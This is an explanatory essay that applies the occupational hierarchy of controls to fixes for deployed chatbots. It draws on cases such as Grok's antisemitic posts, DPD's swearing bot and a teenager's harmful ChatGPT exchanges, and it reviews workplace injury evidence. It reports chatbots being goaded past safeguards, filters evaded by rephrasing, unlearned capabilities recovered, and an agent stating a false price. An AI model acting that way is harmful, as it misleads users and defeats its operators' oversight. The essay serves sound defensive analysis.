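# How reliable are the fixes applied to deployed AI systems? The hierarchy of controls as a ranking

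## The hierarchy of controls and the fixes it ranks

The hierarchy of controls is a ranking of protective measures from occupational safety. Employers use it to decide what to do about a hazard, such as a toxic solvent or an unguarded blade. Measures that remove the hazard rank above measures that depend on people being careful. Companies that run AI systems face a similar decision when a model already in public use behaves unsafely. They can withdraw the product, return to an earlier version of the model, retrain it, block some of its outputs, give it new instructions or limit how long people may talk to it. Each of these is a fix, meaning any measure that reduces unsafe behaviour in an AI system after its release. (AI developers often say "mitigation" instead.) Ranking these fixes by the hierarchy gives a prediction of which ones will be reliable.

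In July 2025 the AI company xAI had to choose fixes within hours for its chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users of the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that xAI had just changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. The new prompt instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. At about 7 p.m. Eastern time, a statement on Grok's account said that the posts were being removed and that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The Australian Computer Society reported that xAI also restricted Grok to producing images instead of text replies, and the German broadcaster DW quoted a line about updating the model as well.

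xAI gave its fuller diagnosis later. In a statement carried by iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed outdated code that for 16 hours had left Grok open to influence from users' posts, extremist ones included. The underlying language model, it said, had nothing to do with it. xAI removed the code and promised to publish a new system prompt. On the evening itself, then, the company had reached for a filter, a withdrawn feature and a change to the model before it had publicly explained the cause.

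### The five levels

The best-known version of the hierarchy comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency within the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five levels in order of preference: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment.

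A print shop whose solvent-based inks give off harmful fumes could use any of the five controls. Elimination removes the hazard, so the shop drops the process that needs the solvent. Substitution replaces the ink with something safer, and plant-based ink is the agency's own example. An engineering control leaves the ink in use but keeps the fumes from reaching anyone, for instance with an extraction hood. An administrative control changes how people work, for instance by training the printers or rotating them so that each spends fewer hours at the press. Personal protective equipment is what the printers wear, in this case a respirator.

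NIOSH orders the levels by general effectiveness. Its main reason for ranking the top three highest is that they control exposure "without significant human interaction". A hood draws off fumes whether or not the printer is thinking about them. A respirator protects only a printer who wears it correctly every time, and training and job rotation require continuing effort from workers and supervisors.

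Engineering controls vary in quality too. According to CDC, the best ones are part of the equipment's original design, block the hazard at its source, need little action from the user and don't get in the way of the work. They also prevent users from modifying or interfering with them, which matters a good deal for AI products because some users try hard to defeat the safeguards.

Administrative controls also rank low because they leave the hazard in place, according to *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety. Shorter shifts in a contaminated area reduce each worker's exposure, but the area stays contaminated. Depending on people and leaving the hazard in place usually go together, so it rarely matters which weakness an employer has in mind, but some AI fixes have only one of them.

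Both agencies warn that a substitute brings its own risks, which need to be compared with the old ones. CCOHS suggests replacing benzene, which causes cancer, with toluene, but still tells employers to monitor exposure to any substitute.

Employers often cannot start at the top of the hierarchy. Elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is being designed, but the hardest to adopt once it is running. Existing workplaces with poorly controlled hazards therefore tend to use administrative controls and protective equipment. NIOSH says employers must provide protective equipment while other controls are being developed, so the hierarchy allows stopgaps. It also allows employers to combine controls. In one of the Canadian examples, a worker uses a scissor lift instead of a ladder, gets training in safe procedures and wears a harness.

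Every fix to a deployed AI system is a retrofit, so if NIOSH's account of existing workplaces applies, AI companies will probably try the lower levels of the hierarchy first.

### The three-step version for products

Not every version of the hierarchy has five levels. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) described NIOSH's pyramid as one version of a flexible concept, and a Canadian standard adds a layer for alarms and warning signs between engineering and administrative controls. The version most relevant to a consumer chatbot has three steps, in order of priority: inherently safe design, guards and protective devices, and information for end users. It appears in *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), which two international standards bodies wrote for the people who draft product standards.

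The guide's reasoning is close to NIOSH's. Protection inherent in a product's characteristics is likely to remain effective, but even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated", and users might not follow the information they receive. The guide forbids designers from using instructions as a substitute for safe design or guards.

Guide 51 fits chatbots better than a factory scheme does in one respect, because it covers products in the home. An employer can require workers to take training and wear equipment, while a manufacturer has far less control over a household. The guide also makes designers responsible for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined as use the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Goading a public chatbot into offensive remarks surely counts. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, explained the July posts by saying that Grok had been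 "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to "be manipulated". Under Guide 51, he was describing a design fault, because manipulation by users was easy to predict.

### What there is to fix in a deployed product

A chatbot or AI agent includes more than a model, and most fixes don't change the model. The model consists of weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it turns input into output. The system prompt is ordinary text, separate from the weights. Filters are separate programs, often trained classifiers, that block the model's inputs or outputs. Session state is the record of the current conversation, which the model processes again with each new message. Account rules set who may use the product, how much and on what terms. Permissions determine what the model can access and do beyond producing text, such as reading files, sending email or posting in public.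 Conventional code connects these parts, and xAI traced the July fault to that code.

Retraining and rollback act on the weights. Retraining changes them, by anything from light fine-tuning to a new training run, and rollback replaces them all with those of an earlier version. A new instruction changes only the system prompt, so a company can write and release it in minutes. The effect can be large, for better or worse. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". A session limit caps the number of turns or the time a user may spend. It acts on session state when it ends a conversation and on account rules when it sets a daily allowance.

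AI companies already sort their fixes roughly along these lines. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates measures that alter a model's weights or training to limit what it can do from measures that shape how it responds. Its other groups are detection and intervention, access control, and support for the wider ecosystem. A much larger catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, arranges 831 mitigations from 13 documents in four categories, including governance, technical and operational controls.

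These schemes group measures by kind, so a company in xAI's position would learn what its options were but very little about which to prefer. Some researchers have deliberately left the order open. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), an early study of models that write software, lists many mitigations without ranking them, on the grounds that the right choice depends on the system, its costs and the model's capabilities. Instead, it offers the safety engineering principle that the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

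Schwab, a software engineer who applied the hierarchy to software in a blog post, argued that engineers who stack up defences without ranking them tend to add measures that make a failure less likely and overlook removing its cause. For example, a team might work hard to secure sensitive user data when it could stop keeping the data. Schwab also argued that stacking puts the number of defences ahead of their quality and blurs the difference between a barrier and a rule that somebody has to read and obey.

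### Where each fix falls

NIOSH's criteria, applied to AI products, give the following placement.

| Fix | Part it changes | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the product or a feature | The whole product or one function | Elimination | A function that no longer runs exposes nobody |
| Rollback | Weights | Substitution | An earlier model replaces the faulty one, and brings back its own faults |
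| Retraining | Weights | Substitution (doubtful) | A changed model replaces the old one, but the capability may survive |
| Removing a permission | Permissions | Engineering control | The model cannot carry out the action, whatever text it produces |
| Filter | Filters | Engineering control | It stands between model and user and needs no action from the user |
| Session limit | Session state or account rules | Engineering or administrative (doubtful) | Code enforces it, but it only shortens exposure |
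| New instruction | System prompt | Administrative control | It works only if the model follows it |
| Usage rules and warnings | Account rules | Administrative control | They work only if users comply |
| Optional safeguards, such as parental controls | Account rules | Personal protective equipment (loosely) | They protect only people who switch them on |

Companies have used the top row. When the parcel firm DPD's chatbot swore at a customer in January 2024, the firm said it had "immediately disabled" the AI element (Fortune, 2024). *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap did the same in 2026 after its AI agent confirmed a false price. The supermarket chain Woolworths took a step close to rollback when it reversed a change meant to make its chatbot Olive more personable. After the change, Olive had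 begun to mention its "mother" to customers.

Elimination was quick and cheap in these cases, whereas NIOSH expects the opposite in a workplace that is already operating. A company can switch off a chatbot far more easily than a factory can stop using a chemical, but it can also switch the chatbot back on. DPD said in the same statement that the AI element was being updated, so it was using elimination, the strongest control in the hierarchy, as a temporary measure. Factories usually use respirators for that purpose.

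The session limit is hard to classify because NIOSH's criteria and the Canadian ones point to different categories. It looks like an engineering control because software enforces it and the user cannot switch it off. But CDC describes cutting the duration or frequency of exposure as an administrative control, and the cap does not change the model itself. The classification also depends on the fault. The cap prevents the conditions for a fault that occurs only in long conversations, as Microsoft believed was the case with its Bing chatbot when it capped sessions in 2023, but if the model can misbehave on the first turn, the cap only reduces the number of turns.

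Harm may also build up across conversations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of exchanges with ChatGPT. The model had given harmful advice, and the exchanges were spread over many separate chats, so a cap on each conversation would not have limited the total across them.

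Retraining belongs near the top of the hierarchy only if it removes the unwanted capability from the model. If the capability remains and the model has only stopped displaying it, retraining works more like a guard around the hazard. Researchers have tested this by trying to bring back removed knowledge. "Machine unlearning" is a family of methods meant to delete a specific capability. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning techniques suppress harmful capabilities in most situations, but that determined users can recover them through prompting or further training.

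Filters only partly pass NIOSH's test, though they look like the most secure of the engineering controls. A user of a hosted chatbot cannot modify the filter, which runs on the company's computers, but can still rephrase a request until the filter misses it. Anyone who downloads a model with openly published weights can run it without a filter.

### An ordering made for AI

Ziosi and colleagues have tried to apply the ranking explicitly to AI. Starting from Guide 51, they order mitigations by the level at which each reduces risk, from data to model to system to ecosystem. Data-level measures filter what a model learns from, so they come closest to inherently safe design. Model-level measures include fine-tuning and unlearning. System-level measures, such as monitoring and filters, control a model in use as one component of a larger system. Ecosystem-level measures include documentation, incident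 reports and other information that helps outsiders protect themselves.

The order broadly matches the table above, since changes to the model come before barriers around it and information comes last. The top level is mostly unavailable for a product already on the market, because filtering the training data helps only when the company trains another model.

They set out this ranking but doubt that it predicts effectiveness. Their evidence comes from the data level, where the ranking should be most reliable. Filtering training data seems able to produce models that robustly lack knowledge in complex domains such as science and engineering, but it does not robustly remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. If so, a fix's effectiveness depends on the hazard as well as the level, and the ranking alone cannot predict it. Grok's hate speech was a form of toxicity, so filtering, the highest-ranked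 measure, might have done little to prevent it.

Fixes at the lower levels also have weaknesses. Monitoring reduces risk only if a warning leads to timely action, such as human review, restricted access or a rollback. Techniques that steer a model's behaviour while it runs remain brittle. These problems weaken the case for trusting a fix because of its rank, though they don't overturn the ranking itself. A company still has to test each fix against the specific fault it is meant to correct.

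### Three senses of reliability

Any such test has to settle what "reliable" means, because a fix can succeed in one sense and fail in another.

The plainest sense of reliability is reliability in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make the product fail. The Who Gives A Crap customer asked an honest question about a confusing email and got a false answer. Reliability in this sense depends on how often the fault occurs across normal conversations, so a fix that cuts the rate from one in a hundred to one in a million succeeds.

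Reliability under attack differs from reliability in ordinary use, because an attacker deliberately looks for the rare case where a fix fails. Fortune reported that DPD's chatbot told a customer it was barred from swearing, but swore when the customer asked it to. That attack took no skill. Researchers measure reliability under attack by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour, which depends heavily on who is attacking. Static attacks come from a fixed list, while adaptive attacks change in response to the defence, so a fix that stops every attack on the list may still fail against someone who keeps trying. Unlearning, for example, does well in ordinary use but badly under attack.

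A fix can also weaken over time without anyone attacking it, because the company updates the model or people start using the product differently. DPD blamed its chatbot's outburst on an error after a system update the day before. CCOHS points out that even engineering controls in factories stay reliable only with proper maintenance. Ziosi and colleagues expect the signals used for monitoring to degrade as models and users change together. They add that developers evaluate many controls on short interactions, although the most severe harms develop gradually.

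Stopgaps can also become permanent over time. CDC's rule is that employers provide protective equipment while better controls are under development, but it sets no deadline. A print shop could hand out respirators for years while its extraction hood is still being designed, and an AI company could rely on a line in a system prompt for just as long while it works on a better fix.

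## The argument for the ranking and where the analogy strains

The hierarchy of controls is based on the idea that a protective measure works only while certain conditions hold. Measures at the lower levels depend on people repeatedly making the right choice, and people sometimes choose wrongly because they are tired, rushed or uninformed. So, other things being equal, these measures fail more often than those at the higher levels.

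For example, a passenger who reclines nearly flat in a moving car loses contact with the shoulder belt, which then no longer works properly. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) compares three remedies. A manufacturer could build a seat that cannot recline past a safe angle, add a switch that prevents driving while the seat is flat, or print a warning in the owner's manual. Nearly all manufacturers chose the warning. It works only if the passenger sees it, understands it and is motivated to obey it, while a seat with a limited angle requires none of those steps. Studies found that most people did not know about the hazard.

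Controls differ in how much they depend on people. Scharf, Vaught and colleagues (2001) write in *Toward a Typology of Dynamic and Hazardous Work Environments* that workers have a part at every level except elimination, because somebody has to operate and maintain the barriers. But the print shop's hood needs only occasional servicing by one technician, while its respirators need every printer to act correctly on every shift. The respirator's weakness is that someone must choose to use it each time.

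The ranking usually comes with the further assumption that measures higher up are, on average, harder to design and introduce. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) lists this among the ranking's basic principles. It helps explain why employers need a ranking, since few people would settle for the weak measures if the strongest were also the easiest.

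### Whose cooperation a fix needs

For a deployed AI system, the same argument can start from whether each fix needs the cooperation of the user, the model or the operator (the company running the product).

Usage rules, warnings and parental controls depend on users or their parents to cooperate. An instruction in the system prompt depends on the model following it in every reply, whatever else the conversation contains. Retraining also depends on the model, because a trained habit of refusing helps only if it carries over to the current request. A filter works without the user's or the model's cooperation, but the operator has to keep it running and up to date. Removing a permission or withdrawing a feature requires only that the operator not restore it.

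Schwab classes monitoring as a mixture of administrative control and protective equipment, since someone still has to act on each alert. Monitoring is easy to misclassify because it looks automatic.

The resulting order is close to NIOSH's, except that retraining ranks lower, nearer to written instructions. The original argument's premise about familiar human failings needs new evidence, since a model does not get tired or resent a rule. It fails for other reasons, such as text elsewhere in the conversation that conflicts with the instruction. Researchers have to measure how often this happens, because they cannot infer it from studies of workers.

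### Users who search for gaps

Solvent vapour escapes through a gap in a hood if it drifts into it, whereas a hostile user looks for the gap. In his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, Bruce Schneier describes this as the difference between programming "Murphy's computer", which must survive random errors, and "Satan's computer", which must survive an intelligent opponent who keeps trying.

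*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) illustrates the point with a message sent over a network. The sender attaches a check value computed from the message, so the receiver can reliably tell if noise has corrupted it. Someone who deliberately alters the message can compute a new check value to match, so the check won't reveal the change.

Product designers know that some people defeat safeguards. In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”* describes chain saws from the 1980s with a guard on the tip of the bar to prevent dangerous kickback. The guard made some cuts impossible, so many users took it off and left it off. These users wanted to cut wood, not to cause kickback, whereas someone attacking a chatbot often wants exactly the output that the fix is meant to prevent.

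Repeated attempts make even a small failure rate serious. Suppose a fix misses a fraction p of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance it stops all n attempts is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is 1−(1−p)^n. If the fix misses 1% of attempts, the chance of a breach is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. Keeping that chance below 1% over 500 attempts would require a miss rate of about one in 50,000.

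Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate how many are needed. A user who keeps sending the same blocked request may never get through, while one who revises the request after each refusal may need far fewer attempts than the formula implies. Attempts can also come from different people, and once someone finds wording that works, others can copy it.

Against a hostile user, a fix's reliability depends partly on whether the attacker can influence what the fix relies on. The attacker writes part of the text that the model reads along with its instructions, and chooses how to phrase the requests that a filter must recognise as harmful. A removed permission depends on the operator's code and settings, which a chat message normally cannot change. The case for the ranking is therefore stronger at the top than in the middle. A filter may still be more reliable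 than an instruction, but it can't be counted on to keep working as a hood does.

Maintaining a filter also has no natural end. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that safety work can stop when society tolerates the remaining risk, whereas security work against an adversary who adapts has no such criterion and stops only where the system's owner decides. A filter under attack therefore needs the kind of continuing effort that CDC associates with administrative controls and protective equipment.

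### When the user is also the person at risk

The printer who breathes the fumes has good reason to want the hood to work, but AI companies cannot count on users wanting a fix to work. A chatbot's user may be the person the fix protects, the person it protects others from, or both. The users who goaded Grok into offensive posts exposed other people to them. Someone in distress who asks for dangerous advice is at risk himself, but also has a motive to rephrase the request until it passes the filter.

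Cigarette lighters posed a similar problem. According to In Compliance Magazine, disposable lighters carried a warning to keep them out of the reach of children, but adults did not follow it, and children were seriously injured and several died. The industry then made lighters harder to light, at the urging of the US product safety regulator. The child was both misusing the lighter and in danger from it, but the warning relied on an adult to act, as parental controls on a chatbot do.

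This difference mostly strengthens the case for the higher levels, because they depend less on a user whose cooperation is uncertain. ISO/IEC Guide 51 supports this by instructing designers to allow for vulnerable consumers, who often cannot understand the hazard. But the harder-to-use lighter also inconvenienced adult smokers. A chatbot company that cannot tell its vulnerable users from the rest must similarly inconvenience everyone or leave some people unprotected.

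### Hazards that do useful work

Elimination helps only if the work can go on without the hazard. A cook, for example, needs the flame. Scharf and colleagues explain that in longwall coal mining, the pressure of the unsupported roof makes the coal easier to cut, so the miners need a hazard that might kill them.

The green transformer boxes in American backyards are another case. In the 1970s small children crawled into boxes that had accidentally been left unlocked. The manufacturers could not remove the high voltage, which the boxes needed to function, or seal the boxes permanently, because repair crews needed access. They made the boxes harder to get into and added a label, "Mr. Ouch", designed and tested to frighten children away. The In Compliance Magazine article reports that its writer knows of no child hurt by a labelled box since. That is one person's recollection, and the better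 locks may be the reason, but the label was still a sensible choice despite being a low-ranked measure.

General-purpose models often resemble the transformer. A model that can warn people about dangerous combinations of medicines must know which combinations are dangerous. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, usually performance. Their extreme example is a proposal to build AI systems no more advanced than those of 2010. Those systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the benefits of better ones are so large that many developers would ignore the proposal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses how developers might justify claims that a frontier model is safe, likewise puts elimination first and accepts that it may be impossible.

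Elimination takes away less of a system's usefulness when the hazard is easy to separate from the function. A parcel firm's chatbot does not have to swear to do its job, so customers would lose nothing if it no longer could, but they lose the service if the firm switches off the whole chatbot, as DPD did. Before giving up on elimination, companies can look for something narrower to remove, such as a single feature.

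When companies can't cleanly remove a hazard from an AI system, they usually turn to barriers such as guardrails. Ziosi and colleagues warn that guardrails can let harmful behaviour through or unduly restrict legitimate use. Undue restriction matters more for AI than in the print shop. An overpowered hood wastes some electricity, but an overcautious filter withholds answers users want, which gives the company a commercial reason to loosen it.

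### Substitutes and their unknown faults

Laughery and Wogalter point out that when the United States and other countries banned chlorofluorocarbons in hair spray to protect the ozone layer, the replacement increased the hazard to the person holding the can. Remotely operated mining machines reduced the operator's risk of being trapped by a roof fall but increased the risk of being struck by equipment.

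An employer who replaces one well-studied solvent with another can look up what the new one does to the lungs, but a new or retrained model has no comparable record. Although its developer can test it before release, Ziosi and colleagues report that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, regularly misses failures. Any new faults may also have little to do with the one being fixed. Dung and Mai cite experiments in which training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code led to undesirable behaviour in many other areas.

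Rollback has an advantage over retraining because the company already knows many of the earlier version's faults from its time in public use. Both count as substitution in NIOSH's hierarchy, but for an AI company the difference between a known substitute and an unknown one may matter more than the difference between two levels. The advantage shrinks if the product around the model has changed since the earlier version was in service.

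### Layers against rank

Many AI safety researchers and companies emphasise layering fixes more than ranking them. They expect every safeguard to fail sometimes and rely on others to catch what it misses, an approach called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing work well together even though none is fully effective alone. People often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up.

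Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times, whereas a single safeguard ten times as reliable fails once in a hundred. In that case, a company should combine many mediocre fixes and not worry about their rank. But if the ten always fail in the same circumstances, together they are no more reliable than one.

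Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful inputs. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of harmful inputs get past all three. If instead half of each layer's misses are inputs that all three miss, those shared misses make up 5% of harmful inputs. Chance overlaps among the remaining misses add only about 0.01 percentage points, so about 5% get through, fifty times as many as in the first case. A fourth layer that missed the same shared inputs would not bring the figure below 5%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is about 10% in the first case and over 99% in the second.

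Well before chatbots, engineers learned not to assume that redundant safeguards fail independently. One method of making software reliable is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, and found that versions written by different people sometimes contained the same mistake, as Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) recounts. Physical safeguards can fail together too. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which argues for defence in depth, describes an accident in which a bomb fell from an aircraft that was breaking up, defeating three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms.

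AI layers may be even more alike than programs written by different people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models resembling itself. A filter built from the same family of models as the chatbot could therefore miss the same requests that fool the chatbot. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making models behave as intended against seven conditions in which they might fail. The three cheapest methods, which all fit into the usual training process, shared almost all their weaknesses. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It gives reasons to expect shared failures but doesn't measure how often they occur.

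Testing alone cannot show that layers fail independently when the claimed reliability is extremely high, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. A joint failure expected once in ten billion trials would take billions of trials to check. Designers have to build differences into the layers instead. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends layers with partially independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component does not defeat them all.

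What each fix depends on gives a rough indication of whether fixes will fail together. A system prompt instruction and safety training both work through the model, so a message that gets the model to disregard one may defeat the other too. A separate filter depends on a different component, and removing a permission works regardless of how the message is interpreted. Fixes from different levels are therefore more likely to fail separately than fixes from the same level.

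A weaker fix can therefore sometimes add more than a stronger one. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one whose weaknesses overlap with those of existing methods. A company that already has two good filters might gain more from a mediocre session limit than from a third filter, but one could not tell this from the ranking.

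The hierarchy lets employers combine controls. Scharf and colleagues go further and think several levels should operate at once, "more like a simultaneity than a strict hierarchy". They also object that the hierarchy treats controls as independent of one another, an assumption they call untested.

### An order for considering fixes

The ranking has never been based on measurements. Ralph Barnett, one of its early proponents, wrote in 1985 that it was "born out of consensus, not research" (quoted in In Compliance Magazine). He thought it was an important tool but saw many counterexamples. For example, cars and aircraft have hundreds of hazards that nobody can eliminate or guard against, and if each had its own warning, people would stop heeding the warnings. An operator who adds a line to the system prompt after every incident might run into a similar problem.

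The category a fix belongs to depends on how people define the system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. The filter is an external control if the system is the language model alone, but part of the design if the system includes the filter. Its effect on users is the same either way, so a label such as "design" or "guard" isn't by itself evidence of how well a fix works.

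The argument therefore depends heavily on other things being equal. Liberati and colleagues object that the hierarchy sorts measures by superficial features and neglects how well each one is made and whether it fits the hazard. Training, for instance, can mean a lecture or a realistic group simulation. "Filter" can likewise mean anything from a list of banned words to a classifier trained on thousands of attacks. Liberati and colleagues doubt that the hierarchy predicts success in hospitals, though they allow that it may be useful for structured brainstorming.

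Despite these objections, the ranking still gives an order in which to consider fixes, starting with those that need the least repeated cooperation. A company that settles for a lower-ranked fix should explain why. The ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between levels are or when a product is safe enough.

A fix that is considered first can still be applied later. After vapour from spilled petrol ignited at the pilot lights of gas water heaters, manufacturers introduced warning labels and a public education programme. Four years later they decided to enclose and raise the pilot light, and the whole effort took 17 years. Under the ranking, they could still have used the labels as a stopgap, but they would have considered the redesign from the start.

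## What workplace and industrial records show

If the hierarchy of controls doesn't predict which measures work in factories and hospitals, there is little reason to expect it to do so for chatbots. In a Campbell systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) compared broad types of safety measure across industries. They knew of no earlier review that had done so.

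The review covered 100 studies of 120 interventions. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, and 30 were controlled before-and-after studies, which compare workplaces that adopted a measure with others that did not. The other 54 used serial measures, meaning repeated injury counts before and after a change.

The table gives their main pooled results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means the measure made no difference, and 0.5 means it halved the odds of injury. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval. If it includes 1, the measure may have had no effect.

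| Type of measure | Follow-up | Controlled before-and-after studies | Randomised trials | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 12 months | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) | Strong |
| Several measures combined, for individuals and organisations | Up to 12 months | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) | 0.88 (0.67–1.17) | Moderate |
| Counselling and group discussion | Up to 12 months | No estimate | 0.67 (0.38–1.21) | Limited |
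| Teaching | Up to 12 months | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | No estimate | Limited |
| Enforcement of safety law | 12–36 months | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) | Moderate |
| Physical training | Up to 12 months | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) | No estimate | Limited |
| Administrative controls | Any | No estimate | No estimate | Insufficient |

Engineering controls performed much better than the others, but the 0.28 comes from only two studies, one of a safer bin for used needles and blades and one of a safer box cutter. The bin greatly reduced injuries involving the bin itself (odds ratio 0.18) but only modestly reduced injuries from sharp instruments overall (0.85). A filter that blocks one kind of harmful output could likewise make only a modest difference to harmful output overall.

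Two studies of loggers in West Virginia give a more direct comparison. Companies that began using feller-bunchers, machines that replace some dangerous chainsaw work, had an odds ratio for injuries of 0.27 compared with the rest of the industry. A separate initiative, which gave company representatives eight hours of training backed by site visits and incentives, had an odds ratio of 1.00 (confidence interval 0.44 to 2.27), so the training could have helped somewhat or done harm. Companies that could afford the machines may also have differed from the others in other ways.

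Laws show a similar contrast. A US law requiring hospitals to use safer needle devices had an odds ratio of 0.68, with a very narrow interval. A rule requiring training in surface mines did not meaningfully reduce injuries.

But measures aimed at people's behaviour sometimes worked well. A Swedish telephone company tried four ways of reducing its drivers' accidents. The odds ratio for accidents was 0.53 with group discussions, 0.60 with practical driver training and 0.72 with a bonus shared by each work group. It was 1.39 with a safety campaign, so accidents may have risen, though chance could explain the increase. All four measures are administrative controls, so knowing the category would have helped the company very little in choosing among them.

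Strict enforcement can also make a low-ranked measure effective by leaving workers much less choice about following it. Metalworkers in Norway had to wear eye protection and lost their jobs if they ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the reduction lasted for the ten years of follow-up. The evidence comes from simple injury rates in one setting, but a 93% fall is large enough to take seriously.

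### When nobody has to decide

Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that engineering controls work best when they do not depend on someone choosing to use them each time ("decision-to-use"). Their clearest evidence concerns needlestick injuries, in which health workers prick themselves with used needles and risk infection.

In two studies, employers trained staff to use safer devices and then removed the old ones. Injury rates fell to 20% and 49% of their earlier levels. A Texas hospital introduced safety syringes and needleless systems but left the older devices available, and its injury rate fell only to 78% of its earlier level. Leaving the old devices available may not explain the whole difference, because the studies used different devices and the reviewers rated the Texas study as low quality.

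In another study, workers still had to trigger a sheath to cover the needle and could forget to do so, but they could not go back to the old devices because their employer had removed them. The odds ratio was 0.62.

The pooled results are less clear. In the controlled studies, passive devices, which work without any action by the user, had an odds ratio of 0.31, but the review gives no comparable figure for active devices. In the studies with serial measures, active devices had an odds ratio of 0.55 and passive ones 0.58. Dyreborg and colleagues read these figures as favouring passive devices, but the figures show no real difference between the two types.

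The needle studies therefore better support a narrower lesson, that the unsafe option should be removed. An AI company that releases a safer model but still lets customers choose the old one is in roughly the same position as the Texas hospital.

Equipment also cannot help if staff do not use it. One community hospital and one medical centre bought mobile lifts so that staff would not have to lift patients by hand. Few staff adopted them, and the injury rate at the medical centre did not change. A mobile lift is classed as an engineering control, but it still depends on a nurse fetching it.

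### Gaps in the workplace evidence

The reviewers rated the evidence as high-quality for only 32% of the interventions and low-quality for 42%. Their searches ended in July 2015. Workers nearly always knew they were part of a safety intervention, which can change how they behave and what they report.

Employers also tend to act after a bad period, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway. A redesigned paper-mill line had an odds ratio of 0.44, but its accident rate before the redesign was about six times that of the comparison department, so some of the improvement may have been a return to normal.

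The largest gap in the evidence is on administrative controls. The review found only two interventions of this kind and could not estimate their effect. There is some evidence on training, which the review counts separately although CDC classes it as an administrative control. There is almost none on rules and procedures, the closest workplace equivalents of a line in a system prompt.

Dyreborg and colleagues also define their categories differently from NIOSH. They put elimination and substitution under engineering controls, along with surgeons' double gloves and firefighters' protective uniforms, which NIOSH would call personal protective equipment. Both the gloves and the uniforms worked well, with odds ratios of 0.33 for punctured gloves and 0.36 for leg burns. So part of the evidence for engineering controls comes from protective equipment, the lowest level of NIOSH's hierarchy, and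 the review cannot show that each of the five levels outperforms the one below it.

It is also unclear how long the benefits last. Five long-term interventions with repeated measurements gave limited evidence that engineering controls had only a small effect after three years or more. The logging machines had a much larger effect over a similar period, but that result comes from a single study.

Later research has not filled these gaps. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), carried out by RAND Europe, examined 53 reviews published from 2015 onwards. It found that evidence was sparse and the studies were often poor. Many lacked objective measures of safety, and some measured what workers knew but not whether injuries fell. Twelve of the reviews focused on education and training, and only four on technology and engineering.

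The workplace evidence supports a rough division between changing the equipment or process, which usually works better, and urging workers to be careful. It doesn't support treating the five levels as a precise scale.

### Robbers and violent patients

A few studies in the review involve hostile people, and their results are mixed.

Liquor stores in a programme that changed cash handling and improved lighting and signs had fewer robberies than stores outside it, and the benefit was greater where owners followed more of the programme's advice. In a randomised trial of a similar programme, where businesses chose which recommendations to adopt, the odds ratio was 0.88, a difference that chance could explain. A law meant to reduce violence in healthcare was associated with an odds ratio of 0.52 in emergency departments and 0.63 in psychiatric units, though the interval for psychiatric units was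 wide enough to include no effect.

These results are counts of robberies, assaults and injuries, so they do not show whether robbers studied the new arrangements and found a way past them, as someone making an adaptive attack on a chatbot would. Robbers also risk arrest with every attempt, unlike most chatbot users. Even the favourable results are therefore weak evidence of how a filter would perform against a persistent attacker.

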